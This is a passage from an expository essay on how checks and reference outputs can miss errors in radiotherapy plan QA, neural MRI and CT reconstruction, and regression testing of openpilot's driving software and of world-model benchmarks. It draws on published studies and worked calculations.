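Since γ is a minimum, searching nearby points can only lower it. A point with a planned dose of 1 Gy is short by 0.029 Gy, so its γ is at most 0.48. The pass rate is 100%, but over the whole treatment the tumour receives about 68 Gy instead of 70, as if the patient had missed one of the 35 sessions.

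A dose tolerance of 2% would reveal the error in the tumour, where γ would be about 1.45 if the dose is uniform. But if the tolerance is still 2% of the maximum dose, every point with a planned dose below 69% of the maximum would pass. The pass rate could remain high if the tumour occupies a small part of the map.

The gamma index also squares the dose difference, which discards its sign. A hospital that kept the sign could find this underdose quite easily by averaging over patients, because the same fault would affect all of them. Miften and colleagues cite a series of 1,591 single-point measurements whose differences from the calculated dose had a standard deviation of 1.7%. If the scatter is independent between patients, the average over 20 patients has a standard error of about 0.4%, so a shift of 2.9% would be obvious.

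The pass rate also doesn't show where the failing points are. A 20 by 20 cm film scanned at half-millimetre resolution has 160,000 points. A lymph node 2 cm across covers 0.8% of the film. If every point in the node failed and all the others passed, the pass rate would still exceed 99%. Miften and colleagues recommend excluding points that receive very low doses, which raises the node's share. But even if only a quarter of the film remained, the pass rate would be about 97%.

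The pass rate also depends on the software that computes it. Miften and colleagues sent the same pair of maps, one calculated and one measured on film, to several makers of comparison software. Under a 3%/2 mm rule, their benchmark program gave a pass rate of 97.1%, and one maker's program gave 94.5%. A hospital that requires 95% would accept the plan with the benchmark program but investigate it with the other.

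### Pass rates against organ doses

Nelms, Zhen and Tomé (2011), in *Per-beam, planar IMRT QA passing rates do not predict clinically relevant patient dose errors*, tested whether a high pass rate means that a patient's organs receive the right dose. They introduced four types of error into each of 24 plans for head-and-neck cancer, giving 96 data sets. They used the original plans as simulated measurements. For each data set, they computed the pass rates of the individual beams and the dose errors in the patient, such as the change in the average dose to a salivary gland or in the maximum dose to the spinal cord.

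Correlations between pass rates and organ errors ranged from −0.295 to 0.653. If pass rates were informative, the correlation would be close to −1, because organ errors would be small where pass rates were high. The strongest correlations were positive, so larger organ errors tended to occur where pass rates were higher.

The types of error may explain this odd result. According to Miften and colleagues, the errors included a wrong value for radiation leakage through the leaves and a wrong model of the beam's blurred edge. Extra leakage changes the dose slightly over a wide area, so it can stay within tolerance at every point of every beam but add up in an organ when the beams are combined. An edge error can make many points fail in narrow strips while barely changing an organ's average dose. Mixing the two could easily produce a positive correlation.

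Nelms, Zhen and Tomé adjusted the size of the errors so that the pass rates were similar to the ones hospitals commonly achieve. This suits a study of everyday practice, but it narrows the range of pass rates, which weakens any correlation. A pass rate far below the usual range might still be a useful warning.

Another objection to Nelms, Zhen and Tomé is that they examined beams one at a time. *Sensitivity of a helical diode array device to delivery errors in IMRT* reports better results from measuring all the beams together. With a 3%/2 mm rule, a separate measurement of the dose at the centre and an inspection of where the points failed, the check detected the simulated errors that could have affected patients, though the sample was small. The paper agrees with them about errors that change the dose everywhere, such as leakage. A gamma comparison cannot detect these if the physicist first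 rescales the maps to match, as some do. Rescaling would completely hide the 2.9% underdose.

Unintentional errors can also pass. In *Real-world examples of sensitivity failures of the 3%/3mm pass rate metric*, Nelms, Jarry and colleagues (2013) describe five cases from hospitals preparing a treatment system for use. All five had high pass rates, but stricter analysis found a significant systematic error in each. Four of the five errors were easy to fix once noticed.

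### An outside audit

Hospitals that want to join certain clinical trials must first pass an audit by the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC) in Houston. IROC sends each hospital a phantom, a model of part of the body with a target and organs inside. The hospital scans it, plans a treatment, positions it and irradiates it, as it would a patient. *Credentialing for participation in clinical trials* explains that phantoms of a given type are built identically, contain the same kinds of dosimeter and are analyzed the same way, so hospitals all face the same test.

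The limits for the head-and-neck phantom are generous. It passes if the dose is within 7% of the plan and the steep edge is within 4 mm of its planned position. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports that 82% of 1,139 irradiations passed between 2001 and 2011. With a dose limit of 5%, only 69% would have passed.

Hospitals normally run their own check on the plan before irradiating the phantom. In a 2014 study that Miften and colleagues discuss, Kry and colleagues compared the results of this check with the audit results for 855 irradiations from 2003 to 2013. They treated the audit as the test oracle and calculated the hospital check's sensitivity, the share of audit failures that it had flagged. Overall sensitivity was between 2% and 18%, depending on how they interpreted the hospitals' reports. Sensitivity for particular measuring methods ranged from 3% to 54%. No threshold gave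 any of the devices both good sensitivity and good specificity (the share of audit passes correctly let through).

*Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* reports about 4,000 measured checks over three years at one centre, none of which found an error that required a new plan. Staff repeated about 15% of the measurements for reasons such as equipment failures and setup mistakes. The checks also missed some data-entry errors, which staff later found by reviewing patients' charts. *A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* found a failure rate of 2.3%. At that rate, about 90 of the 4,000 checks would have failed. The centres may differ in their patients, machines and limits, but the six-year review warns that a hospital whose plans never fail may have an insensitive check. In its own data, measurements at a single point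 were far more sensitive to dose errors than gamma comparisons of a whole plane.

### Is the audit a fair standard?

The audit covers more steps than the hospital check. A hospital that misplaces the phantom on the treatment table may fail the audit, and no earlier measurement of the plan could have predicted that. But misplacement does not seem to be the main cause of failure. According to *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice*, more than 58% of the discrepancies are systematic dose errors, and dose calculation errors affect 68% of failing phantoms, compared with 17% of passing ones.

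Phantoms also seem to respond to errors in beam delivery much as patients do. In *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors*, Edward, Pollard‐Larkin and colleagues (2025) deliberately moved the beam-shaping leaves in plans for two of the phantoms. Random shifts of up to 2 mm changed the average dose to the target by at most 2.8%. Opening the two rows of leaves by a total of 2 mm changed it by up to 8%. Others have reported similar changes for patients' plans.

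Edward and colleagues also examined the effect of dose size. The audit delivers about 6 Gy in one session, whereas head-and-neck patients typically receive 2 Gy. A smaller dose takes less time to deliver, so the leaves have to move faster and may be less accurate. On the older of two machines, leaf errors were 17% larger at 2 Gy, but the accuracy of the delivered dose changed by no more than 1%. The team notes that both machines were well maintained, and that older or neglected ones might do worse. Kry co-wrote the paper, so this defence of the audit comes from people close to it.

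A stronger complaint is that the audit misses too much. With a dose limit of 7%, it would have passed all the random leaf errors that Edward and colleagues introduced. Passing the audit is therefore weak evidence that a hospital's doses are accurate. The loose limit also means that the failures hospital checks missed were large, which makes the checks' low sensitivity worrying.

### Tighter limits and organ doses

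Miften and colleagues responded to these findings by recommending stricter limits. At least 95% of points should pass under a 3%/2 mm rule, not counting points that receive less than 10% of the dose. If fewer do, the physicist should investigate. If fewer than 90% pass, the hospital should not use the plan unless the failing points are clinically irrelevant. They also tell physicists to compare absolute doses without rescaling, and to look at where points fail and by how much.

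The 2.9% underdose would still pass at every point, since the recommendation tightens only the distance. A separate measurement with an ionisation chamber, a small and accurate detector, would be a better check. Miften and colleagues set the chamber's limits at 2% for investigation and 3% for rejection when a hospital uses it alongside film, so a reading 2.9% too low would at least prompt an investigation.

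Tighter dose tolerances make the check more responsive to errors. *Evaluation of a Monte Carlo based EPID system* (2025) reports that pass rates under a 2%/2 mm rule fell steadily as the researchers increased errors in the machine's output, the angle of the beam-shaping device, and the position and size of the radiation field. But acceptable plans also score lower under tighter tolerances. In one series of 73 plans that Miften and colleagues cite, pass rates averaged 98% at 3%/3 mm, 92% at 2%/2 mm and 61% at 1%/1 mm. Tightening helps only if it lowers the scores of bad plans more than those of good ones. McKenzie and colleagues, whose work Miften and colleagues also discuss, tested this on 15 unacceptable and 9 acceptable plans and found no significant difference between 2%/2 mm, 3%/3 mm and 5%/3 mm. With only 24 plans, they could have missed a moderate difference.

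A more direct remedy is to convert the measurement into an estimate of the dose in the patient's own anatomy. The physicist can then check the dose to the spinal cord, or the dose that at least 95% of the tumour would get, and apply a different limit to each organ. Where the software allows it, Miften and colleagues prefer this to comparing dose maps in a phantom. *Moving from gamma passing rates to patient DVH-based QA metrics* explores the approach on 96 flawed plans made from 24 cases, and concludes that researchers still need to work out which organ-dose errors should trigger action. The estimate also requires another dose calculation. If the hospital uses its planning software for that, an error in the software's beam model can affect both the planned and estimated doses and go undetected.

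### A second calculation

A hospital can recalculate the dose with a second program, which has its own model of the beam, instead of measuring it. *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement‐based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry, Glenn and colleagues, 2019) compared this method with hospital measurements on 339 audit results. At common clinical limits, recalculation was 12 times as sensitive to audit failures as measurement. Neither method was good at finding smaller errors.

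An earlier conference version, Kry's *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods*, reports sensitivities of 6% for measurement and 72% for recalculation across 337 cases. Only 18 of those cases had failed the audit, so measurement found one failure and recalculation found 13. With so few failures, the twelvefold difference in sensitivity is imprecise. However, the 95% confidence intervals (almost 0 to 27% for measurement and 47% to 90% for recalculation) do not overlap, so recalculation's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

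Flagging more plans can always raise sensitivity, so Kry also compared the methods across all thresholds. He calculated the chance that a randomly chosen failing case would look worse than a randomly chosen passing one. This was 0.60 for measurement and 0.79 for recalculation, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs often fail on the same inputs. Recalculation succeeded here because the second program used beam models that the auditors had prepared, so it did not share a hospital's mistakes in fitting its own model. Those mistakes were also common among the audit failures. Recalculation would probably lose much of its advantage in a group of hospitals with accurate beam models and badly maintained machines.

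Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* makes a similar objection. The company sells measuring arrays, including two that did worse than recalculation in the comparison, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the company is right that a calculation made before treatment cannot show that the machine's output is wrong that day, or that the leaves cannot follow the plan. Some hospitals also use the machine's log of its leaf positions. Edward and colleagues caution that a log may miss a badly calibrated leaf, because it records the machine's own reading of the leaf's position.

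Professional guidance covers both methods. *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification*, by Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues, gives guidelines for second calculations as part of a wider quality programme. *Sensitivity and specificity of secondary dose calculation for head and neck* notes that this guidance deals mainly with the dose at single points, whereas current programs can usually calculate the full three-dimensional dose. The evidence supports using a second calculation on every plan and keeping some physical measurements to catch faults in the machine.

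### Plans that come from learned software

Most of this evidence concerns conventional planning systems, which calculate dose using physics that engineers wrote into the program. None of the studies reports separate results for plans from learned software, so their sensitivity figures may not apply to those plans. The studies do show that a good oracle is not enough. In the steering example, the reference was the old network's own output. Hospitals use a physical measurement, which does not copy the software's mistakes, but their check still missed most of the audit failures. It failed to use much of what the detectors had recorded, because its tolerance did not depend on the organ and its summary left out location.

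A hospital can check a learned planner's leaf positions in the same way as any others, because the detectors respond to the radiation regardless of how the plan was made. This check helps catch plans that require movements the machine cannot make, but it does not catch mistakes made before the dose calculation. If a network leaves out the last centimetre of a tumour when outlining it, or works from a scan that another network reconstructed wrongly, the machine may still deliver the resulting plan perfectly and score 100% on the check.

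Researchers have also trained networks to predict the pass rate from calculated doses, so that hospitals could measure less often. In 2025, one group did this with 710 plans it had measured. Even a perfect prediction would only reproduce the result of the gamma comparison, including the 100% pass rate for a tumour that receives 2.9% too little radiation.

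## Medical scans reconstructed by neural networks

A radiotherapy plan starts from a scan of the patient, and in some scanners a neural network now helps produce the image. If the network gets part of the anatomy wrong, everyone who later uses the image works from that error, usually without a second image to check against.

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), each measurement records how strongly one pattern of light and dark stripes contributes to the image. Coarse stripes carry the overall shapes, while fine stripes carry edges and small details. A standard calculation, the inverse Fourier transform, recovers the image from a full set of measurements. Collecting a full set takes time, and the patient has to lie still, so hospitals would like to collect fewer measurements. In computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays, fewer measurements can also mean less radiation.

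The mathematical form of the problem is

y = Ax + e,

where x is the true image written as a list of pixel values, A describes what the scanner measures, e is noise, and y is the recorded data. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, give a typical MRI example with 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 unknowns, and only 16,384 measurements. With so many more unknowns than equations, infinitely many images fit the data equally well.

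Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels and gets 10. The pixels could be (5, 5) or (9, 1). These two images differ by (4, −4), which adds nothing to the sum, so the scanner can't detect the difference. The null space of A is the set of all changes to an image that leave the measurements the same. In the MRI example, it has 49,152 dimensions, three quarters of the total.

To pick one image, the software needs an assumption about what images look like. A classical method, total-variation minimisation, assumes that brightness mostly stays the same from one pixel to the next. Among the images that fit the data, it picks the one with the least total change between neighbours, here (5, 5). A network learns its assumption from examples. Developers take full scans, delete most of the measurements, and adjust the weights until the network's output from the remaining data resembles the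 full image. If the pair was usually (9, 1) in the training scans, the network will tend to produce (9, 1), even for a patient whose true values are (5, 5). Researchers call such errors hallucinations, whether the network adds a structure that the patient lacks or removes a real one.

### A stroke worth 0.03 decibels

The usual reference output for a reconstruction network is the image from the full scan. Developers compute the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all pixels of the squared difference, and often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

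PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(peak brightness² / MSE).

This score is measured in decibels, and higher is better. Another common score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, then averages the results over the image.

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, work out what happens to the PSNR when a reconstruction erases a lesion. Let the lesion fill a fraction f of the brain, let the mean squared error elsewhere be b, and let the error inside the lesion be r times as large. The overall error is then

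f × rb + (1 − f) × b = b × (1 + f(r − 1)),

so the PSNR falls by 10 × log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)).

A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, a ball nearly 6 mm across, occupies a fraction f of 1 in 14,000 of a 1.4-litre brain. If the error inside the lesion is 100 times the error elsewhere, the PSNR falls by about 0.03 decibels. PSNR varies far more than this from one patient to the next. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran one network on four brain scans in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, and the PSNR had a standard deviation of 0.77 decibels, about 25 times that drop.

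The calculation assumes the factor of 100, so it shows only that the score can miss a lost lesion, not how often networks lose one. Squaring also discards the sign of the error, as it does in the gamma index, so erasing a bright lesion affects the score as much as adding an equally bright false one.

Developers can also feed the reconstructed image back through A and check that it reproduces the measurements. This catches images that contradict the measurements, but (5, 5) and (9, 1) both pass in the two-pixel example. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a more realistic case. The researchers pasted a detail into a brain scan. The detail left almost no trace in the measurements, and the network reconstructed the scan without it.

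Phantoms are less useful for testing these networks than they are in radiotherapy. Scanner phantoms usually contain discs, wires or bars on a uniform background. A linear method reconstructs the sum of two objects as the sum of their separate reconstructions, so its performance on a wire is a good guide to its performance on a patient. Neural networks are not linear, and Kc and colleagues argue that phantom results do not indicate how a network will reconstruct anatomy.

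Radiologists can judge whether a picture shows the disease, but researchers rarely record their judgement alongside the scores. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI and found only 18 that recorded both a score and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. The count relies on titles, abstracts and index terms, so the true number may be higher. Radiologists also disagree with one another. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public competition in MRI reconstruction, six radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed disease. Their agreement was 0.457 for scans accelerated four times and 0.386 for those accelerated eight times, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

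One hospital comparison in the review comes close to testing the clinical question. Sixty-six patients had both a ten-minute scan and a two-minute scan reconstructed with machine learning, and two radiologists reached the same main diagnosis from both scans in 65 cases. In the other case, a possible small stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan's thicker slices, rather than the network, may have caused this. Even if the network was the cause, one case in 66 is compatible with any true rate of such cases up to about 7%.

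### Three tests on six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) started the dispute about these networks with *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They ran three tests on six networks that had performed well, four for MRI and two for CT.

The first test looked for tiny changes with large effects. For an image x with measurements y, a search program looked for a small change r that makes

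‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

as large as possible, where f is the network and ‖ ‖ measures overall size. Such a search repeatedly calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input alters the output most, and takes a step that way. Calculating the gradient requires the network's weights, although the verdict depends only on the output images.

In the second test, the team added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images and looked for them in the reconstructions. In the third, they gave the networks more measurements than in training. Neither test requires access to the weights, so a hospital could run them on a sealed product that accepts raw data from outside.

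| Network | Task | Tiny worst-case changes | Inserted symbols and letters | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | brain MRI | image dissolves into noise | preserved | cannot accept them |
| DAGAN | brain MRI | no result described | badly blurred | worse |
| Deep MRI | heart MRI | severe false structures | preserved | better |
| MRI-VN | knee MRI | misleading false structures | partly degraded | no improvement |
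| Med 50 | CT | moderate instability, severe artefacts | no result described | worse |
| Ell 50 | CT, trained only on ellipses | no result described | all lost | much worse |

The smallest perturbation to the Deep MRI input was invisible but produced a false structure that Antun and colleagues thought a doctor would find hard to dismiss. The largest made the image almost unrecognisable, which is arguably less dangerous, since nobody would base a diagnosis on it. With AUTOMAP, a small heart symbol in the brain image faded as the perturbation grew, and the result looked like ordinary scanner noise.

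Deep MRI did badly in the first test but kept every inserted symbol, though its training data contained none. Success in one test was a poor guide to success in another. The third test matters in practice because some scanners let the operator choose how much data to collect for each patient, and with three of these networks a longer scan could give a worse picture.

It is harder to say whether such perturbations arise in real scanning. Antun and colleagues added random noise to one of the perturbations that harmed Deep MRI, and the false structure remained, so the harmful inputs fill a region around that perturbation. Gottschling and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, then tried random noise alone, without searching for a harmful perturbation. They drew 100 samples and picked the worst result by eye, which showed a false dark area. A single fresh sample also produced one. This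 is better evidence that ordinary noise can cause artefacts, but it concerns one network, and its relevance depends on whether a real scanner is as noisy. Antun and colleagues accept that large statistical tests might show that such artefacts are infrequent.

### Recovering what the scanner barely measured

Gottschling and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let x be an image of a healthy brain and x′ the same image with a tumour. Suppose that

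- the network reconstructs both images to within a small error η, and
- the two sets of measurements, Ax and Ax′, differ by at most η, because the tumour lies close to the null space.

The two outputs must then differ by at least ‖x′ − x‖ − 2η, since each is within η of its own true image. The inputs differ by at most η. Somewhere, therefore, the network magnifies a change in its input by a factor of at least

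(‖x′ − x‖ − 2η) / η.

In the paper's illustrated example, the tumour has size 0.4 and changes the measurements by only about 0.0056. A network that reconstructed both images, with and without the tumour, to within 0.0056 would magnify some changes in the measurements about 70 times. Noise no larger than 0.0056 could then add a tumour to a healthy patient's scan or hide a sick patient's tumour. A network trained on the two images made both errors. If the tumour lay exactly in the null space, the two sets of measurements would be identical and no method could get both images right.

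The argument applies to every reconstruction method, learned or not. In the same demonstration, a classical method stayed stable because it did not show the tumour at all, which is hardly better for a patient who has that tumour. The measurements contain too little information about the tumour, and the remedy is to collect measurements that are sensitive to it.

Checking the output against the measurements does not rule out the instability the theorem describes either, because a network that recovered both images perfectly would pass that check and still be unstable. The theorem does not establish whether a particular network satisfies its conditions. Gottschling and colleagues think many will, because the null space is so large and networks are trained to fit every example closely. But a large null space does not by itself show that pairs of healthy and unhealthy real scans differ mainly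 within it.

### The case for the networks

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained more than 25 networks themselves and searched for the measurement noise e that maximised the error

‖f(y + e) − x‖, subject to ‖e‖ ≤ η.

They ran the same kind of search against total-variation minimisation. This is harder because the search has to calculate gradients through every step of the classical method, which is a long optimisation. In every setting, including real knee scans, they found networks at least as robust as the classical method. The networks did better under medium and high levels of random noise. Worst-case noise did far more damage than random noise, and the difference was similar for both kinds of method.

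In an experiment with simulated images of ellipses, strong worst-case noise made a network draw extra ellipses. The classical method drew them too when the team gave it the same noisy measurements. The search for worst-case noise had in effect added faint ellipses to the data, so the network was reconstructing something present in its input. On the knee scans, strong noise caused tiny vessel-like structures in the fat near the edge but left the medically important centre largely intact.

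Genzel and colleagues disagree with Antun and colleagues partly because the two teams tested the classical method differently. Antun and colleagues gave it perturbations they had designed to harm the networks, and it withstood them well. Genzel and colleagues designed perturbations for each method separately, which is fairer because a method can easily withstand an attack aimed at another method's weak points. They also found that perturbations designed for the classical method did not transfer to the networks.

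The teams also tested different networks. Genzel and colleagues added random noise to the measurements during training. When they trained one network without this noise, in a test on handwritten digits, its error rose sharply once worst-case noise reached about 15% of the signal. They suspected that the networks in the earlier experiments had been trained without noise. The lack of noise may explain some of the failures, but not AUTOMAP's, since Antun and colleagues state that its training data contained added noise.

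Finally, the two groups differed in what they counted as a failure. Antun and colleagues displayed reconstructed images and pointed to the false structures. Genzel and colleagues also displayed images but relied mainly on curves of total error, which they considered the proper measure for this kind of problem. A curve of total error can look good even when a small lesion disappears from the image, for the same reason that the PSNR can.

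Genzel and colleagues make a good case that using a network does not inevitably cause instability. They do not claim that all networks are stable, and their results do not change the fact that six failed. Their search can also miss the worst input, although they made this less likely by running it from several random starting points and keeping the most harmful result.

Buğday et al. (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, search for perturbations that provoke false structures in the images produced by networks whose design incorporates the scanner's physics. They hope to collect enough examples to train a detector, and describe detection as an open problem.

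### Flagged patches

The most useful recent measurements come from Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but state that the paper does not represent its policy. Their method compares a network's image with the full-scan reference one small square at a time. Within each square, it calculates how well the two images agree at each level of detail, from coarse to fine. Agreement normally fades at the finest levels, where noise dominates. If it fades at too coarse a level, the program flags the square as a possible hallucination. The team set the cut-off using hallucinations they had already identified, either by eye with a medical officer's advice or from the mathematics of the null space.

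| Task and method | PSNR (decibels) | Squares flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CT, sharpening network (SRGAN) | 36.74 | 3.7% |
| CT, newer sharpening network (SR-WGAN) | 39.93 | 4.2% |
| MRI, full data, inverse Fourier transform | 30.54 | 1.0% |
| MRI, one third of the data, inverse Fourier transform | 27.67 | 30.6% |
| MRI, one third of the data, network | 28.18 | 21.9% |
| MRI, one third of the data, total variation | 28.13 | 21.4% |

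The newer CT network has a clearly better PSNR and a better SSIM, but more flagged squares. Kc and colleagues can't tell whether it hallucinates more or only produces more false alarms. SRGAN's share of flagged squares rose from 3.7% to 6.5%, or about four squares per image, on CT images with a sharper texture than its training images. In MRI, the network and the classical method perform almost equally well, which is consistent with the results of Genzel and colleagues.

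These percentages are not rates of misdiagnosis, because a flagged square may contain a false blood vessel or just harmless smoothing. All the CT test images also came from one patient, and the team had used five of that patient's images to set the cut-off. The MRI figures come from four scans of children, while the network had trained on scans of adults. When the team reviewed the flagged MRI squares with a medical officer, nearly all showed some anomaly, but the team also found distorted brain folds that the program had missed.

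The review by Mai and colleagues shows that researchers have looked least for erased or added structures in images from generative methods, though it does not estimate how often hospital scanners make these errors. Generative methods learn to produce realistic images and then adjust them to fit the scanner's measurements more closely. They include generative adversarial networks, in which a second network tries to tell real images from generated ones, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Rewarding realism encourages convincing detail whether or not the scanner recorded it. About 39% of the generative studies in the review mention hallucination or instability, but only 11% had radiologists assess the images. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) warns that the risk of lost or false tissue features grows as scanners collect less data, which is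 when developers most want to use these methods.

A generative model can produce several images from one set of measurements, and disagreement among them can be a sign of error. But Mai and colleagues point out that a model that removes a lesion with high confidence may remove it from every image, so the images would agree closely where they are all wrong.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA began reviewing learned reconstruction before this dispute started. FDA (2019) records the clearance of GE's Deep Learning Image Reconstruction for CT as a class II device, the middle of three risk classes. According to *GE gets FDA nod for deep-learning CT reconstruction* from the trade site AuntMinnie, GE presented the product as combining the image quality of the older standard method with the low dose of newer ones. GE used a 510(k) submission, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially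 equivalent to one already legally on the market. The older product thus serves as a kind of reference, like the old version in a regression test, though the maker has to argue that the new device is as safe and effective and need not match the older product's images pixel by pixel.

FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has included the flagging program of Kc and colleagues since September 2025. The entry recommends the program to developers of CT and MRI software who may later file a 510(k) submission, and lists the product category of GE's software as one the program suits. The entry doesn't require developers to use the program, and it sets no acceptable share of flagged squares. Developers choose the cut-off themselves, on clinical or theoretical grounds, so two companies could report different hallucination rates for identical images. The program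 also needs a reference image, so it can test a product during development but can't monitor its output at runtime for a patient who has had only the fast scan.

A more direct test would start from full scans of patients with known lesions, delete measurements to imitate a fast scan, and count how often radiologists still find the lesions in the reconstruction. A detection program called a model observer can stand in for the radiologists, although Mai and colleagues found none in their 263 studies. Kc and colleagues caution that such tests cover only the lesions their designers included, while hallucinations vary unpredictably. Mai and colleagues also found no named public dataset of raw MRI measurements from patients with acute stroke or bleeding in the brain.

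## Updates to learned driving software

Developers of driving software need to compare the new version with an older one every time they change the code, while makers of scan software make this comparison when they apply for clearance. Most companies keep these tests private, but comma.ai publishes its tests of openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance system. Openpilot keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed while a human driver supervises.

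### A recorded drive, run again

openpilot consists of several programs, called processes, that send each other messages. A neural network takes in camera images and outputs the positions of the lane lines and a desired path. A process called plannerd turns this into a plan, and another, controlsd, turns the plan into commands for the car. Further processes handle the radar, the car's location and the driver's attention.

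comma.ai's documentation page *Process replay* describes the project's main regression test. It takes a recorded stretch of driving for each make of car, feeds the recorded messages to one process at a time, and compares the output with that of an earlier run that the developers accepted. Developers can tell the test to ignore particular fields or messages. An exact comparison works only if a process always gives the same output for the same input, so comma.ai first had to stop its processes from relying on the computer's clock.

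If a developer tidies up plannerd's code without meaning to change what it does, any difference in the output is a mistake. Replay is also useful for deliberate changes, because it shows which outputs they affect. Suppose she next makes the car brake earlier for stopped traffic. The planned acceleration should now differ in some messages, but the steering should not. The test lists the fields that changed. If only the acceleration is listed, she stores the new outputs as the reference, but if the steering is listed too, she has broken something.

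An exact comparison with the old software's outputs cannot show whether a change is an improvement. comma.ai once replaced the method openpilot used to estimate the error in a car's steering-angle measurement. The old method let cars run too far to the inside or outside of bends, and the new one fixed this. An exact comparison would have rejected the correction.

The documentation lists nine processes that the test covers, and the driving network is not among them, though the list may be out of date. When comma.ai retrains the network, the test still gives plannerd the old network's messages from the recording, so plannerd's output stays the same whatever the new network does. All nine processes could therefore pass even if the new network steered the car into obstacles.

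A separate test, model replay, runs recorded camera images through the network itself. It is useful when engineers change the software or chip that runs the network but not its weights, since the outputs should then match apart from rounding. Retraining slightly changes almost every output, so an exact comparison with the old network fails almost everywhere. Developers then need another oracle, such as the path a human driver took through the same scene. They can also use a simulator, which restores the closed loop by moving the car according to the network's output, provided its images are realistic enough.

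openpilot has one safeguard that works the same way with any network. A device called the panda sits between openpilot's computer and the car's internal wiring, and its hand-written code checks every message to the car against fixed safety rules. comma.ai develops this code according to the automotive standard ISO 26262 and MISRA C, a set of restrictions on the C programming language that rules out many common errors.

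Suppose one such rule lets the steering angle change by at most one degree every tenth of a second. If a faulty network outputs a command to change the angle by 20 degrees at once, the panda blocks it. Engineers can test this rule thoroughly, or even prove that the code implements it correctly, because it involves only a few numbers. But the panda doesn't use the camera images, so the driver has to notice a slow drift towards the kerb that stays within the limit at every step.

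### Better on average, worse on school buses

After retraining, developers usually start with accuracy, the share of test cases a model gets right. It can rise despite many negative flips, so developers also need the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong / all cases.

Positive flips are the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. Here is an example with 10,000 images:

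| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, and the negative flip rate is 3%. The two accuracies alone don't determine the flip rate, because anywhere from none to all of the new version's 800 errors could be on images that the old version got right.

The 300 negative flips would matter more if they were concentrated in one kind of scene. Suppose 80 of the images show a stopped school bus, the old version got 76 of those right, and 60 of the negative flips are among them. The new version would then be wrong on at least three quarters of the school-bus images, yet it would pass a release rule that only requires overall accuracy not to fall.

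To count negative flips, developers need to know the right answer for each case. A negative flip can only occur where the two versions disagree, so for a network that sorts scenes into categories, developers can run both versions on fresh recordings and have people examine only the disagreements. In the example, that would be at most 1,300 images instead of 10,000. They would miss the images on which both versions make the same mistake, but those are not regressions. A steering angle almost always changes a little between versions, so developers would first have to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement.

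Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. A common approach adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total = error on the training examples + λ × disagreement with the old version on examples it got right.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the new version keeps more of the old one's correct answers but has less freedom to improve elsewhere. The penalty leaves out examples that the old version got wrong, so it doesn't push the new one to copy those errors. It gives no direct protection in situations missing from the training data, which include many of the rare ones that worry developers most.

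### When the test itself changes

So far, the test has stayed the same while the software changed. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, instead kept a model's weights fixed and changed the program that tested it.

The models tested are world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop and which developers use in driving and robotics, among other things. The test used IntPhys 2, a benchmark of 1,012 synthetic videos in 506 pairs. In one video of each pair, something physically impossible happens, such as an object passing through a solid barrier. The model passes if it scores the other video as more plausible. The tester has to specify only which video should score better, not what the score should be, so this oracle avoids the difficulty of defining a correct image.

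Huo and colleagues ran each pair in four configurations, which differed in how much of the video the model received at a time. They labelled each pair by the number of configurations in which the model got it right, counting two out of four as inconclusive. They calculated accuracy from the majority verdicts, leaving out the inconclusive pairs.

They compared three versions of the test program for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. The first had a real fault, which the team found by reading the code. It included filler zeros when averaging the model's prediction errors. The second version corrected this. The third deliberately changed how much earlier video the model could use for some of its predictions.

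| Test program | Pairs with a majority verdict | Majority correct | Accuracy | Labels that differ from the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the fault | 470 | 227 | 48.3% | 11 |
| Corrected | 470 | 228 | 48.5% | – |
| Corrected, with less or more context | 442 | 226 | 51.1% | 214 |

Correcting the fault changed accuracy by only 0.2 points because six pairs improved and five got worse. Three of those five went from right in all four configurations to wrong in all four.

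The deliberate change raised accuracy by 2.6 points, although the number of correct pairs fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because 28 fewer pairs had a majority verdict, which reduced the denominator. In total, 114 pairs got worse and 100 got better. Counting negative flips in the majority verdict would have missed some of the 114. In 43 of them, the majority stayed the same while the number of correct configurations fell, for example from four to three.

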